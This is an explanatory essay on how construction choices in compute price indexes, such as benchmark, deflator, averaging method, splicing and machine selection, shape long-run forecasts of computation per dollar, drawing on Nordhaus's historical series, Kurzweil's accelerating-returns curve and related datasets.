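# How index construction choices shape long-run compute trend forecasts

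## What a compute price index measures

A compute price index, or computation cost series, records what a fixed amount of computation costs over time. Most writers on AI use its inverse, price-performance, which is the computing performance a dollar buys. They usually calculate it by dividing a chip's speed in FLOP per second by its price, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Economists have built compute price indexes since the 1960s to find out how much of the spending on computers went to more computing and how much to higher prices.

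The computation used to train an AI system is roughly the training budget multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training cost by a factor of 3.5 a year. Dividing the first by the second implies that the computation each dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. A forecaster who thinks a capability takes a certain amount of computation can predict when a given budget will buy that amount, but the prediction depends on extending a price trend over years or decades.

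### Why no price can be read off directly

Computation has no natural unit like the litre for petrol. A computer carries out many kinds of instruction, each at its own rate, so the economist Triplett, in *Performance Measures for Computers*, calls its speed "a vector, not a scalar". Different users also need different mixes of instructions. Early studies often used the time for one addition to represent overall speed, but additions made up only 13 to 25 percent of instructions in the workloads Triplett cites.

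Buyers also pay for features other than speed, such as memory and storage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index* (2011) compares a typical $1,200 desktop from 2004, with 1 gigabyte of memory and a 60-gigabyte disk, to a $1,200 desktop from 2010, which could have 8 gigabytes of memory and a 700-gigabyte disk. An index that tracked only the sticker price would miss this improvement and show no change over the six years.

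Most old machines cannot run modern tests, which rules out the obvious remedy of running one modern test on every machine. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body, publishes widely used processor benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs that a tester times. For its newest suite, SPEC (2026) raised the memory for one group of tests from 16 to 64 gigabytes, far more than the desktop of 2004 had. Old tests do run on new machines, but they time only the jobs that people already did on old ones. An ideal index would follow the changing mix of tasks and the price of each, but Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, judged the data for it far out of reach.

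### Units of growth

Sources state the same trend in several units. If price-performance grows by a factor *g* each year, the natural-log rate is ln *g*, the base-10 rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) is log₁₀ *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln *g*, and the time per order of magnitude is 1 / log₁₀ *g*. For example, 1.37 times a year is 0.137 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 0.693 / 0.315 = 2.2 years. (The matching digits in 1.37 and 0.137 are a coincidence.)

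| Growth factor per year | Natural-log rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time (years) | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.182 | 0.079 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 1.37 | 0.315 | 0.137 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 1.49 | 0.399 | 0.173 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.693 | 0.301 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 10.0 | 2.303 | 1.000 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Nordhaus reports natural-log rates, so his "62 percent a year" means a factor of 1.86, which most readers would call 86 percent. The same change also gives different percentages when measured as a falling price or as rising performance per dollar. If performance per dollar rises 37 percent a year, the price of the same performance falls 27 percent a year.

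### The choices

Anyone who builds a compute price index has to choose a performance test, and two tests with closely correlated scores can still give different trends. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers, sold between December 1998 and November 1999. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96, but performance per constant dollar improved at a log rate of 24 percent a year on one benchmark and 38 percent on the other. The publishers of the tests could not explain the difference. The size of the gap deserves little weight because the data cover only eleven months and the standard errors are large (19 and 22 percentage points).

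Many AI chip series use the peak speed on the specification sheet instead of measured speed. Epoch AI does this in its current index of chip performance per dollar, multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, and warns that actual performance can differ substantially. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, dismissed peak speed as plainly useless for predicting performance on real programs. Peak figures still give the right growth rate if the ratio of real to peak speed stays constant, so this objection is strongest when that ratio changes over time.

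The price in an index can be the purchase price, a rental rate or the full cost of use. Nordhaus uses the full cost. In his calculation, a machine's owner forgoes 10 percent a year in interest and loses 10 percent to depreciation, so a $10,000 machine costs $2,000 a year before operating costs. That is $1 an hour over the 2,000 hours of use a year that he assumes, but 23 cents an hour if the machine runs around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year. An index of this kind therefore changes when people run their machines for more hours, unlike an index of purchase prices. A widely seen chart, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), uses launch prices. Epoch AI uses estimated purchase prices for the chip or module without its server. For Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, it instead uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips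 look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

Comparing dollars from different years requires a deflator, which is a price or wage index. The choice of deflator matters little over a short period. Epoch AI's index grows 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in nominal dollars. Over a long period, the difference compounds. Nordhaus finds that from 1850 to 2006, growth was 19.1 percent a year with a general price index and 20.6 percent with a wage index. That gap of 1.5 points a year is the difference between a total gain of 7 trillion-fold and one of 73 trillion-fold.

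The builder of an index also decides which machines count. Our World in Data includes only graphics processing units (GPUs) that have trained notable AI models or were designed for machine learning. It excludes ordinary processors and Google's TPUs, a rival kind of AI chip. Epoch AI's index covers 24 chips, including TPUs. Selection can change the trend substantially even within one kind of chip. In 2022, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.95 years for the top GPUs at each date and 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers typically used.

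A series can weight the chosen machines equally, keep only the best at each date (a frontier series), or weight each by sales. Epoch AI weights by spending. Its index was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The performance per dollar of any one chip hardly changed in that time, so most of the rise is a composition effect, meaning that the average rose because people bought different chips.

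Last, a long series has to be spliced together from several tests, because no single test covers the whole period. The usual method is to compare machines that have scores on both the old test and the new one. If a machine scores 50 on the old test and 5 on the new one, the index builder divides every old score by ten. SPEC (2024) warns against this kind of conversion in the manual for its 2017 suite. The suite's reference machine scores 78.8 on the 2006 suite, but that score comes from running eight copies on eight cores, while the 2017 reference figure comes from running one copy on one core. SPEC adds that scores from one suite cannot, in general, be converted to another. It also offers no formula for converting 2017 scores to 2026 scores, and expects the correlation between them to be "far from perfect". The conversion factor would therefore depend on which machine the builder used, and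 any error in it would affect every year whose scores were converted.

### Two machines and two tasks

The weights on tasks matter as much as the weights on machines. Suppose an old machine and a new machine cost the same, but the new one is 10 times faster on task A and 2 times faster on task B. If the old machine takes 100 seconds for a batch of A and 100 seconds for a batch of B, the new machine takes 10 seconds and 50 seconds. The whole job falls from 200 seconds to 60, so the new machine is about 3.3 times faster overall.

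If the *new* machine's time is split equally instead, then in 100 seconds it does 50 seconds of A, which would take the old machine 500 seconds, and 50 seconds of B, which would take the old machine 100. It does 600 seconds of old-machine work in 100 seconds, a sixfold gain. The two calculations differ only in which machine's time they split equally between the tasks. If the machines came out five years apart, the doubling time is 2.9 years by the first calculation and 1.9 years by the second.

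If a user spends a share *w* of the old machine's time on task A and the rest on task B, the gain is 1 / (*w*/10 + (1 − *w*)/2). It ranges from 2 for a user who does only B to 10 for a user who does only A.

SPEC uses the geometric mean, here √(10 × 2) ≈ 4.5, for its overall scores. Its advantage is that the ratio between two machines' scores stays the same whichever reference machine SPEC picks. But it is not neutral between workloads, because total running time falls by a factor of 4.5 only for a user who spends 69 percent of the old machine's time on task A, and there is no particular reason to base an index on that user.

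Computer scientists have argued for decades about how to average a computer's speed across programs. Smith compared three computers on two programs of equal length. The first computer took 1 second on the first program and 1,000 seconds on the second, the second took 10 and 100, and the third took 20 on each. By the arithmetic mean of their speeds, the first computer is about ten times as fast as either of the others. By the geometric mean, the first two tie and the third is faster. The harmonic mean, which for programs of equal length is total work divided by total time, puts the third computer far ahead and the first one last. Smith recommends the harmonic mean because he holds that time is what matters. The geometric mean ties the first two computers even though the second is 9.1 times faster by total time. According to *Choosing the Right Mean*, such a pair would be equal only for someone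 who ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, takes the opposite view for benchmark suites. Nematallah argues that the right mean depends on what the user wants to improve, and that when the tasks have no inherent weights, equal percentage gains should count equally, as they do under the geometric mean. The choice of mean has large effects when gains are uneven. A tenfold gain on one of two tasks is equivalent to a 5.5-fold gain on both under the arithmetic mean, but to a 1.8-fold gain on both under the harmonic mean. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three means as summaries of speedup and leaves the choice of weights to the community, the benchmark's publisher or the user.

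Someone buying a computer can settle the dispute by weighting each program by how often they run it. A price index that covers decades has no single buyer whose usage could set the weights, and its tasks change over time. Nordhaus notes that none of the benchmarks in use weighted tasks by their economic importance. Treating all tasks alike is still a choice of weights, and the choice matters more when machines improve unevenly across tasks. Smith shows that the three means nearly agree when speeds on two programs are within a factor of two of each other, but differ by orders of magnitude when the speeds differ by a factor of a thousand.

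### Slope and level

The slope of an index is its growth rate. Its level is how much computation a dollar buys at a given date. A forecast of when price-performance will cross a fixed threshold needs both:

years to threshold = log₁₀(required level / current level) / log₁₀ *g*

Suppose the threshold is a thousand times today's compute per dollar. Reaching it takes 22 years if compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, and 17 years if it grows by a factor of 1.49. An error in the growth rate shifts the crossing date more when the threshold is further away, while an error in the level shifts it by a fixed amount. If a dollar buys half the compute the index shows, the crossing comes one doubling time later, which is 2.2 years at the slower rate.

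Errors in an index's level can be large. According to Epoch AI's figures, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 trillion. This 2.6-fold gap equals 2.4 years of progress at the index's growth rate, though part of the gap arises because the TPU's price is what Google pays to have it made.

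An index construction choice that multiplies the whole series by a constant does not change the slope. Pricing the bare chip instead of the complete server has this effect, as long as the chip's share of the server's cost holds steady. Such a choice does not affect the forecast if the forecaster measures the threshold on the same index, but it does if the threshold comes from elsewhere, such as a number of FLOP for a training run. A choice whose effect grows or shrinks over time changes the slope, and rescaling the series later does not remove the error.

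### Three kinds of index

A matched-model index tracks the price of each product from one period to the next and averages the changes. A new product counts only from its second period on sale, so if a better product launches at the same price as the one it replaces, the index does not record the improvement.

A hedonic index starts from a regression of price on product characteristics, such as processor speed and memory. It tracks how the price of a product with constant characteristics changes over time.

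A performance-based index divides a machine's price by its speed on set tasks. It can cover every kind of computing machine, as The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out, but it ignores storage and input-output, which made up most of the cost of some systems.

The three methods can disagree about the same products. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the matched-model and hedonic methods disagreed on the prices of AI services. Matched-model indexes also have a selection problem because they average over goods that stay on the market. *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's* observes that the goods that disappear tend to be the ones losing value.

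A made-up example from Triplett shows how the methods differ. A UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, costs $400,000 in 1952. By 1955 it is no longer sold, and its replacement costs $600,000 and performs 1.8 times as well. A matched-model index can't measure the price change, because no machine is on sale in both years. On a performance-based index, the price falls 17 percent, from $400,000 to $333,000 per unit of performance. Triplett's hedonic calculation assumes a regression in which each extra unit of performance adds 70 percent of the UNIVAC's price. The 0.8 extra units bring the expected price to $624,000, so the actual price of $600,000 is a fall of only 4 percent. The performance-based index shows a larger fall because it counts every unit of performance equally, regardless of what buyers would pay for it.

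## Nordhaus's series from hand calculation to 2006

Most price data for computers begin around 1953. To compare modern progress with that of the adding-machine era, Nordhaus, a Yale economist, gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the desktop computers of 2006, and put them on one scale. Later work extends the series to 2022. Two earlier versions of the study, from 2001 and 2002, list the data machine by machine and use slightly different formulas, so a reader can see how much the choice of formula matters.

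### Building the index

On this scale, a person calculating by hand scores one. This person takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and about 80 seconds to multiply them. The VAX-11/780, a 1978 computer that the industry conventionally rates at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), scores about 150 million.

The performance test for machines before about 1944 is addition time, because nearly all commercial machines only did addition. In a 1909 comparison by the Burroughs company, a clerk took nine minutes to add and list a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine.

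To put such times on the same scale as later computers, Nordhaus uses a formula from the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who measured a machine's power by the information it delivers each second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

Memory and word length are in bits, and a word is the data a machine handles at once. The numerator estimates the information in one operation. The denominator is the average time for an operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For hand arithmetic, a word is a five-digit number, or 16.6 bits, and memory is one digit, or 3.32 bits. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0 and the denominator is (49 + 80) / 8 = 16.1, which gives a score of one. A "computation" in this index is much less than an arithmetic operation, since the person finishes an operation only every 16 seconds.

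For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, the index also uses a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. Knight calibrated it on the mix of instructions in real scientific and commercial programs. The formula multiplies memory by word length minus 7, then divides the result by the time for calculation, input and output.

Memory affects the Moravec and Knight measures very differently. For a machine with 32-bit words and about a million bits of memory, doubling the memory raises Moravec's measure by 2 percent. The same change doubles Knight's measure under the formula printed in the 2007 paper, but raises it by 41 percent under the version in *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), which has a square root. For many machines of this period, the series uses the geometric mean of the Moravec and Knight figures.

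Later machines have benchmark scores, first from Dhrystone, a short test program from 1984, and then from the SPEC suites, whose 2000 edition includes chess, word processing and quantum physics. Each switch between tests requires a splice. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, counts one point on SPEC's 1995 suite as 40 MIPS and one point on its 2000 suite as 4. The notes to the 2002 version describe a rougher splice, in which he linked Knight's scores to those from a second source with a factor of 0.84, then multiplied the result by 22.74, an average ratio that excluded outliers.

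The 2001 version of Nordhaus's paper puts recent computers at 1.77 MIPS per megahertz on SPEC and 2.3 on Dhrystone. Splicing the two tests together partway through a decade would shift that decade's growth rate by 2.6 percentage points a year.

Each machine's price is its full cost of use, with interest and depreciation at 10 percent a year each. The stated depreciation rate was 30 percent in 2001 and 20 percent in 2002. Lowering the rate from 30 to 10 percent halves the capital cost of every machine, which changes the level of the index but barely affects its slope.

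Using a single 10 percent depreciation rate for all eras understates the capital cost of postwar machines. When new machines halve the price of computing every year or so, an old one loses far more than 10 percent of its value annually. A 50 percent rate for postwar machines would triple their capital cost relative to adding machines, which would shrink the total gain since 1850 but not change growth within the postwar period.

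### Totals and the choice of deflator

Nordhaus finds that computer power rose 2.05 trillion-fold from 1850 to 2006 and that computations per constant dollar rose 7.1 trillion-fold. The second figure is larger because an hour of computer time in 2006 cost less than an hour of a clerk's time in 1850. His figures imply hourly costs of about 48 cents for the computer and $1.65 for the clerk, both in 2006 prices.

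The 73 trillion-fold gain with wages as the deflator is ten times larger because real wages in Nordhaus's data grew about tenfold, from $1.65 an hour to roughly $16.60.

Nordhaus gives two reasons for measuring the price of computation against wages. Doing so shows its price relative to labour, and a general price index is flawed because it already includes the price of computers. A forecaster still needs the general index to estimate what a given budget will buy, while wages are suited to estimating when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The choice makes little difference for the postwar period, when the price of computing fell about 45 percent a year relative to other prices and 47 percent relative to wages.

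### The break around 1944

To find out how the rate changed over time, Nordhaus fitted a spline regression to 235 observations. The spline is a line through the logarithm of price whose slope can change at set dates, here every ten years from 1945 to 1995.

| Period | Annual fall in price (log rate, percent) | Growth factor of computations per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 1.01 | 115 |
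| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.57 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.53 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.44 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 1.24 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 2.10 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.84 | 1.1 |

In a separate test for a change in trend, 1944 was the most likely year, though the data are not enough to distinguish it from the years around it. This timing fits the arrival of relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs within a few years of each other. Over the long period before that, mechanical calculators had improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten.

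The average for the whole period, 19.1 percent a year, combines 95 years of almost no change with 61 years of growth at about 47 percent a year, so it matches neither era. The later years account for 98 percent of the total logarithmic gain. Starting the series in 1900 instead of 1850 raises the average to 27 percent, with no change to the underlying data. A thousandfold gain takes 36 years at the whole-period average, 15 years at the postwar average and more than a thousand years at the prewar rate.

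The changes from decade to decade are less certain than the break itself. Of the slope changes in the regression, only the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are clearly significant. The slowdown in 1975 is borderline, and the other three changes are far from significant.

The timing of the slowdown also depends on the data and the dates chosen for the slope changes. In 2001, Nordhaus used 107 devices and let the slope change at the start of each decade. He found log rates of 56, 42, 19, 31, 63 and 61 percent for the 1940s through the 1990s. The slowest decade is the 1960s in that version and 1975 to 1985 in the 2007 version. Nordhaus leaves the cause and timing of the slowdown open in the 2007 paper.

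Extrapolating from a single decade would have produced poor forecasts. A tenfold gain takes 10.7 years at the 1975–1985 rate but 3.1 years at the 1985–1995 rate.

A forecast also depends on whether it follows speed or price. In the 2007 data, the median machine of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as the median machine of the 1970s, because small personal computers had joined the mainframes in the sample. A series of typical computer speeds would therefore show a near stall, although the price of a computation fell about twelvefold over the same interval.

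The 2007 paper's table of prices by decade contains a misprint. It gives $76.40 per million computations for the 1950s, up from $25.70 in the 1940s, but the paper's growth rate for the same interval fits a price of 76 cents.

### Checks on the chained index

An index that joins so many tests could drift away from real performance, so Nordhaus checked it directly. A colleague ran a small program on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which did 1 trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. Nordhaus put these times into Moravec's formula and calculated that the computer was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹, so he concluded that the splices had caused no obvious drift.

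The published inputs do not reproduce the first figure. With 32-bit words and the 256 megabytes of memory that the 2002 version lists for a 1.7 GHz Dell, the formula as printed in 2007 gives about 1.5 × 10¹¹. The paper may have used inputs it does not state. But even if 1.5 × 10¹¹ is right, the conclusion mostly holds. The chained index would overstate growth by less than two percentage points a year, assuming the whole gap built up after 1945.

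The experiment covers only addition and multiplication, so it cannot show whether the index tracks other kinds of work. It also tests only the end of the chain. If one splice made the machines of 1960 look too fast and a later splice cancelled the error, the Dell would still get the right score. The result is better evidence for the average postwar rate than for the rates in single decades.

Modern benchmarks agreed in only some of Nordhaus's comparisons. SYSmark98 and WorldBench gave different rates for the same 30 personal computers (38 and 24 percent a year), and they also disagreed on individual programs such as Excel. WorldBench and SPEC gave nearly identical rates, 66 and 67 percent, for seven machines from 1995 and 1996.

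The longest comparison, from 1992 to 2002, is between a spliced WorldBench series and the index. Performance per dollar grew 52 percent a year on WorldBench and 62 percent on the index, with standard errors of two and three percentage points. Over ten years, that difference amounts to a factor of 2.7.

Agreement with other long series supports Nordhaus's estimates less than it appears to, because the series can share sources. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a review by the research group AI Impacts, found that performance per dollar had grown tenfold about every 5 years since the 1940s in Nordhaus's data, and found the same pace in a 2014 dataset by Muehlhauser and Rieber. Both datasets draw heavily on Moravec's figures. In the 2002 version of Nordhaus's data, most of the computers dated 1990 to 1996 use Moravec's original performance scores.

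A third series in the AI Impacts review, by Sandberg and Bostrom, uses a different compilation of data, and its growth rate depends on the performance measure. Performance per dollar improves tenfold every 5.6 years when measured in MIPS, but every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s on LINPACK, a benchmark that solves systems of linear equations. At these rates, a thousandfold gain would take about 17 years on the first measure and 23 on the second.

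### Whether new tasks hide progress

The tasks in the index change from adding columns of figures to playing chess and simulating physics. Nordhaus argues that this makes the index understate progress. His reasoning follows a standard method in price statistics, pricing both an early and a late basket of goods.

Limiting the basket to the early task, addition, hardly changes the index, because addition speed and computer power grew at nearly the same pace from 1900 to 1978. With a basket of today's tasks, the price must have fallen faster, because nobody could carry out those tasks a century ago. The true rate of decline should lie between these two, and Nordhaus's index is at the slower end.

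Data support the first half of this argument, but the second half depends on a price that nobody can observe. In his account of an ideal index, a task that nobody buys enters at its reservation price, the price at which demand falls to zero. For a crash simulation in 1900, that price might have been high but was finite, and any estimate of how far it has fallen since is a guess. Much modern computing also consists of arithmetic that clerks could have done slowly, and the price of that work fell at about the same rate as the price of addition.

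The 1990s offer a better test, because computers could already do both everyday and scientific tasks. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus reported that spreadsheets, word processors and databases had sped up "significantly slower" than the scientific programs in SPEC. He wrote that the disagreement between benchmarks since 1990 cast doubt on whether his argument still held for that decade. The 2007 paper repeats the argument but omits this doubt, even though its own WorldBench comparison also supports the doubt. The index therefore probably overstates progress for ordinary users in the 1990s.

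A different bias, which is easier to measure, does make the index fall too slowly. The index divides the price of a whole computer by its processing power, but a growing share of that price pays for other things. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Nordhaus supposes that computation made up all of a 1965 machine and a quarter of a 2005 one. Removing the other parts then raises the annual price decline from 45 to 48 percent, and he cites this as one reason official computer price indexes fall more slowly than his. A forecaster who extends this series with prices for chips alone therefore changes both the machines and what the price covers.

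### The machines before 1945

The flat part of the series is based on few data points. Nordhaus and his assistant found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three. Many early machines could not multiply, so he assumed multiplication was done by repeated addition. For machines that worked by turning a counter, he assumed a memory of one word.

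Even the abacus is hard to place in the series, because its speed depends on the operator's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. The champion's speed implies about 4.5 times the power of hand calculation, but the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence required a speed only about 10 percent above hand calculation.

The notes to the 2002 version show how uncertain some of the prices are. For the Zuse Z1, a German mechanical computer of 1938, Nordhaus used the cost of rebuilding it in 1989, because nobody knows the original cost. For the Harvard Mark I of 1944, one source gave $200,000 and another $500,000. The price of EDSAC, a British computer of 1949, was between £2,500 and $1 million, and he used Moravec's figure of $100,000.

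A threefold error spread over 95 years changes the annual rate by 1.2 percentage points, twice the estimated prewar rate of 0.6 percent. The three versions also differ on whether prewar prices rose or fell. Before 1940, prices rose 0.8 percent a year in the 2001 version and 1.5 percent in the 2002 version, but in the 2007 version they fell slightly before 1945.

The Muehlhauser and Rieber data differ much more. According to AI Impacts, they show a tenfold gain every 20 years before the 1940s, or a log rate of about 11.5 percent a year. That is still only a quarter of the rate in the decade after 1945, so growth still accelerated, but it is less certain that the change was abrupt. Accounts of one smooth acceleration across the same century also depend on these early points.

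### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

AI Impacts noticed that the cost scale on a chart in a 2001 version of Nordhaus's study differed from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, and suspected that the axis was mislabelled. The group later republished the data and warned users in its *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* that it had not investigated the discrepancy.

The tables in the 2001 version give the cost of a million calculations. The chart based on them labels this cost "per MIPS-E", where MIPS-E is the study's equivalent of a million instructions per second. A reader would take that label to mean the price of a machine with that speed, rather than the cost of using it for one second.

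The figures for the typical computer of 2001 show that Nordhaus's series tracks the cost of using a computer rather than its purchase price. The machine cost $1,730 and ran at 3,100 MIPS, so its purchase price was 56 cents per MIPS, but the table lists $0.000000043. With interest at 10 percent and depreciation at 30 percent, the machine costs $692 a year. Dividing that by 2,000 hours of use (7.2 million seconds) and by 3,100 MIPS gives $0.000000031 per million instructions, and operating costs can account for the rest. The purchase price per MIPS is 13 million times the listed figure, a difference of 7.1 orders of magnitude.

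The data are therefore sound but mislabeled. Converted to purchase prices, the 2001 figure is about 1.8 MIPS per dollar. That is still nine times the roughly 0.2 MIPS per dollar that AI Impacts reads from the Muehlhauser and Rieber series for 2000, though a year's progress explains part of the gap.

The 2007 paper has the same ambiguity. Its text gives prices per million computations per second, but its labour cost for hand calculation is based on 278 hours of work. That is about one million seconds, the time a person who scores one (one computation per second) needs for a million computations.

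The mislabelling does not affect growth rates, which AI Impacts took from the series, but it would mislead anyone who used the level. Reading the chart as purchase prices makes computers look about ten million times cheaper than they were. At a tenfold gain every five years, a forecast based on that level would be about 35 years too early. A forecaster whose threshold is in FLOP also needs to convert from Nordhaus's units. Nordhaus uses 475 units to one FLOP and calls that ratio rough.

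## Charts and fitted curves that show acceleration

Nordhaus's series bends sharply around 1944. Other writers see the same history as one curve that has steepened for more than a century. The two accounts draw on many of the same machines but lead to different forecasts. A forecaster can extend the recent growth rate if growth changed once and then settled, but if growth keeps speeding up, that rate will be too low, and the error will increase with the length of the forecast.

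### The case for a single curve

Much of the data goes back to Hans Moravec. Nordhaus used his formula for computer power, and later compilers reused his list of machines. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the trend famous with a chart in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he updated in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 buys, in constant dollars, for 49 machines. Growth at a constant rate would give a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upward. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

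Kurzweil expects the trend to outlast any one technology. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off near its limits. By then, engineers have moved to another. He counts five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

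The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has republished and extended the chart for years. In his 2009 post *Transcending Moore's Law*, he wrote that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trend. His latest version covers 128 years, and he advises businesses to plan on the trend continuing for another 20.

A chain of S-curves can explain why growth continues, but not why it speeds up. Growth speeds up only if each new technology brings a larger gain than the last or arrives sooner. Kurzweil's history contains only four changes of technology, and the fifth technology, which he dates from about 1958, has already lasted longer than any other on his chart. Jurvetson colours the chip era by type, from ordinary processors to GPUs to chips designed for neural networks. This makes the recent stages look shorter, although all of these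 chips are integrated circuits.

A successor technology also does not always arrive on time. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, the study by Muehlhauser and Rieber behind one of the datasets that AI Impacts reviewed, gives several examples. The capacity of new memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, although Kurzweil's 2005 book had projected that growth to 2016. Hard-disk prices rose after floods in Thailand in 2011 and then stayed comparatively flat, which shows that outside events can interrupt a price trend. The same study found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, which fits Kurzweil's view that price-performance is steadier than its components.

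### Kurzweil's formula

Kurzweil gives an equation for his curve:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11

The fitted curve gives the base-10 logarithm of the calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In 1900 the value is −5, or one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 9.4, or 2.5 billion calculations a second. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

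Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. His forecast dates follow from the equation. The last column of the table shows when the same thresholds would be reached if growth had stopped accelerating in 2000, with the doubling time fixed at 1.2 years.

| Threshold | Kurzweil's curve | No acceleration after 2000 |
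|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2027 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2047 |
| Ten billion human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2067 |
| Ten billion human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2087 |

Acceleration brings the nearest date forward by four years and the furthest by 28. Forecasters can almost ignore curvature when a threshold is a few years away, but they need to account for it when the threshold is 20 orders of magnitude away.

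Kurzweil also offers a model of why growth accelerates, in which computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge about building computers. That knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computation people do, which is their spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. The growth rate of computing power per dollar is therefore proportional to spending. Growth is exponential if spending is constant, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially if spending does.

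The solution Kurzweil prints has an exponent proportional to the square of time, which is not a double exponential. Solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential, so this error does not undermine the model. A bigger problem is that, with realistic spending on computation, the model would predict much sharper acceleration than his chart shows. The growth rate in his fitted curve rises by a factor of 3.4 over the century, so under the model, spending should have risen by the same factor. Actual spending rose far more than that between the age of adding machines and 2000.

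### Which machines are on the charts

The 2001 essay describes its 49 machines as "famous" and gives no other rule for choosing them. Fame is a poor criterion for a price index because machines often become famous for being much better than their predecessors. The notes to the 2005 chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, cite sixteen sources, two of them by Moravec, but do not list the machines, their prices or a selection rule. MIRI could not find the data sources for a later version that runs to 2010, or establish whether Kurzweil had adjusted for inflation, so Muehlhauser and Rieber used another dataset.

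The earliest point on Jurvetson's version, at about 1898, is labeled the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed but never finished. A Trinity College Dublin catalogue entry dates the idea to 1834, about six decades before the plotted date, and describes the machine as part-built by 1871. *A Chronology of Digital Computing Machines (to 1952)*, which Kurzweil lists as a source, records that a committee decided in 1879 that completing it was impossible with Babbage dead. Nobody ever bought or timed the machine, so any speed or price for it is an estimate based on a design.

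Kurzweil's essay begins its account with Herman Hollerith's punch-card tabulator, which is hard to compare with a computer. Nordhaus notes that it could only count. In a government test in 1889, it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds. The builder of the chart must decide whether to treat each card as one calculation, several, or less than one.

These early points affect how much acceleration the chart shows. Kurzweil's formula rises by 5.1 orders of magnitude from 1900 to 1950 and 9.3 from 1950 to 2000, a difference of 4.3 (calculated before rounding). If a machine of 1900 performed 100 times less computation per dollar than the formula assumes, the first gain becomes 7.1 and the difference shrinks to 2.3. If it performed 100 times more, the difference grows to 6.3. One wrong point would change a fit to all 49 machines by less than this, but the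 early part of the chart has few other points to offset it.

### Keeping only the record machines

Jurvetson's chart is a frontier series. He notes that it omits thousands of machines that would fall below the line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. A frontier series suits a buyer who can always choose the best machine. Unlike an average, it also can't be pulled down by large numbers of cheap, weak computers.

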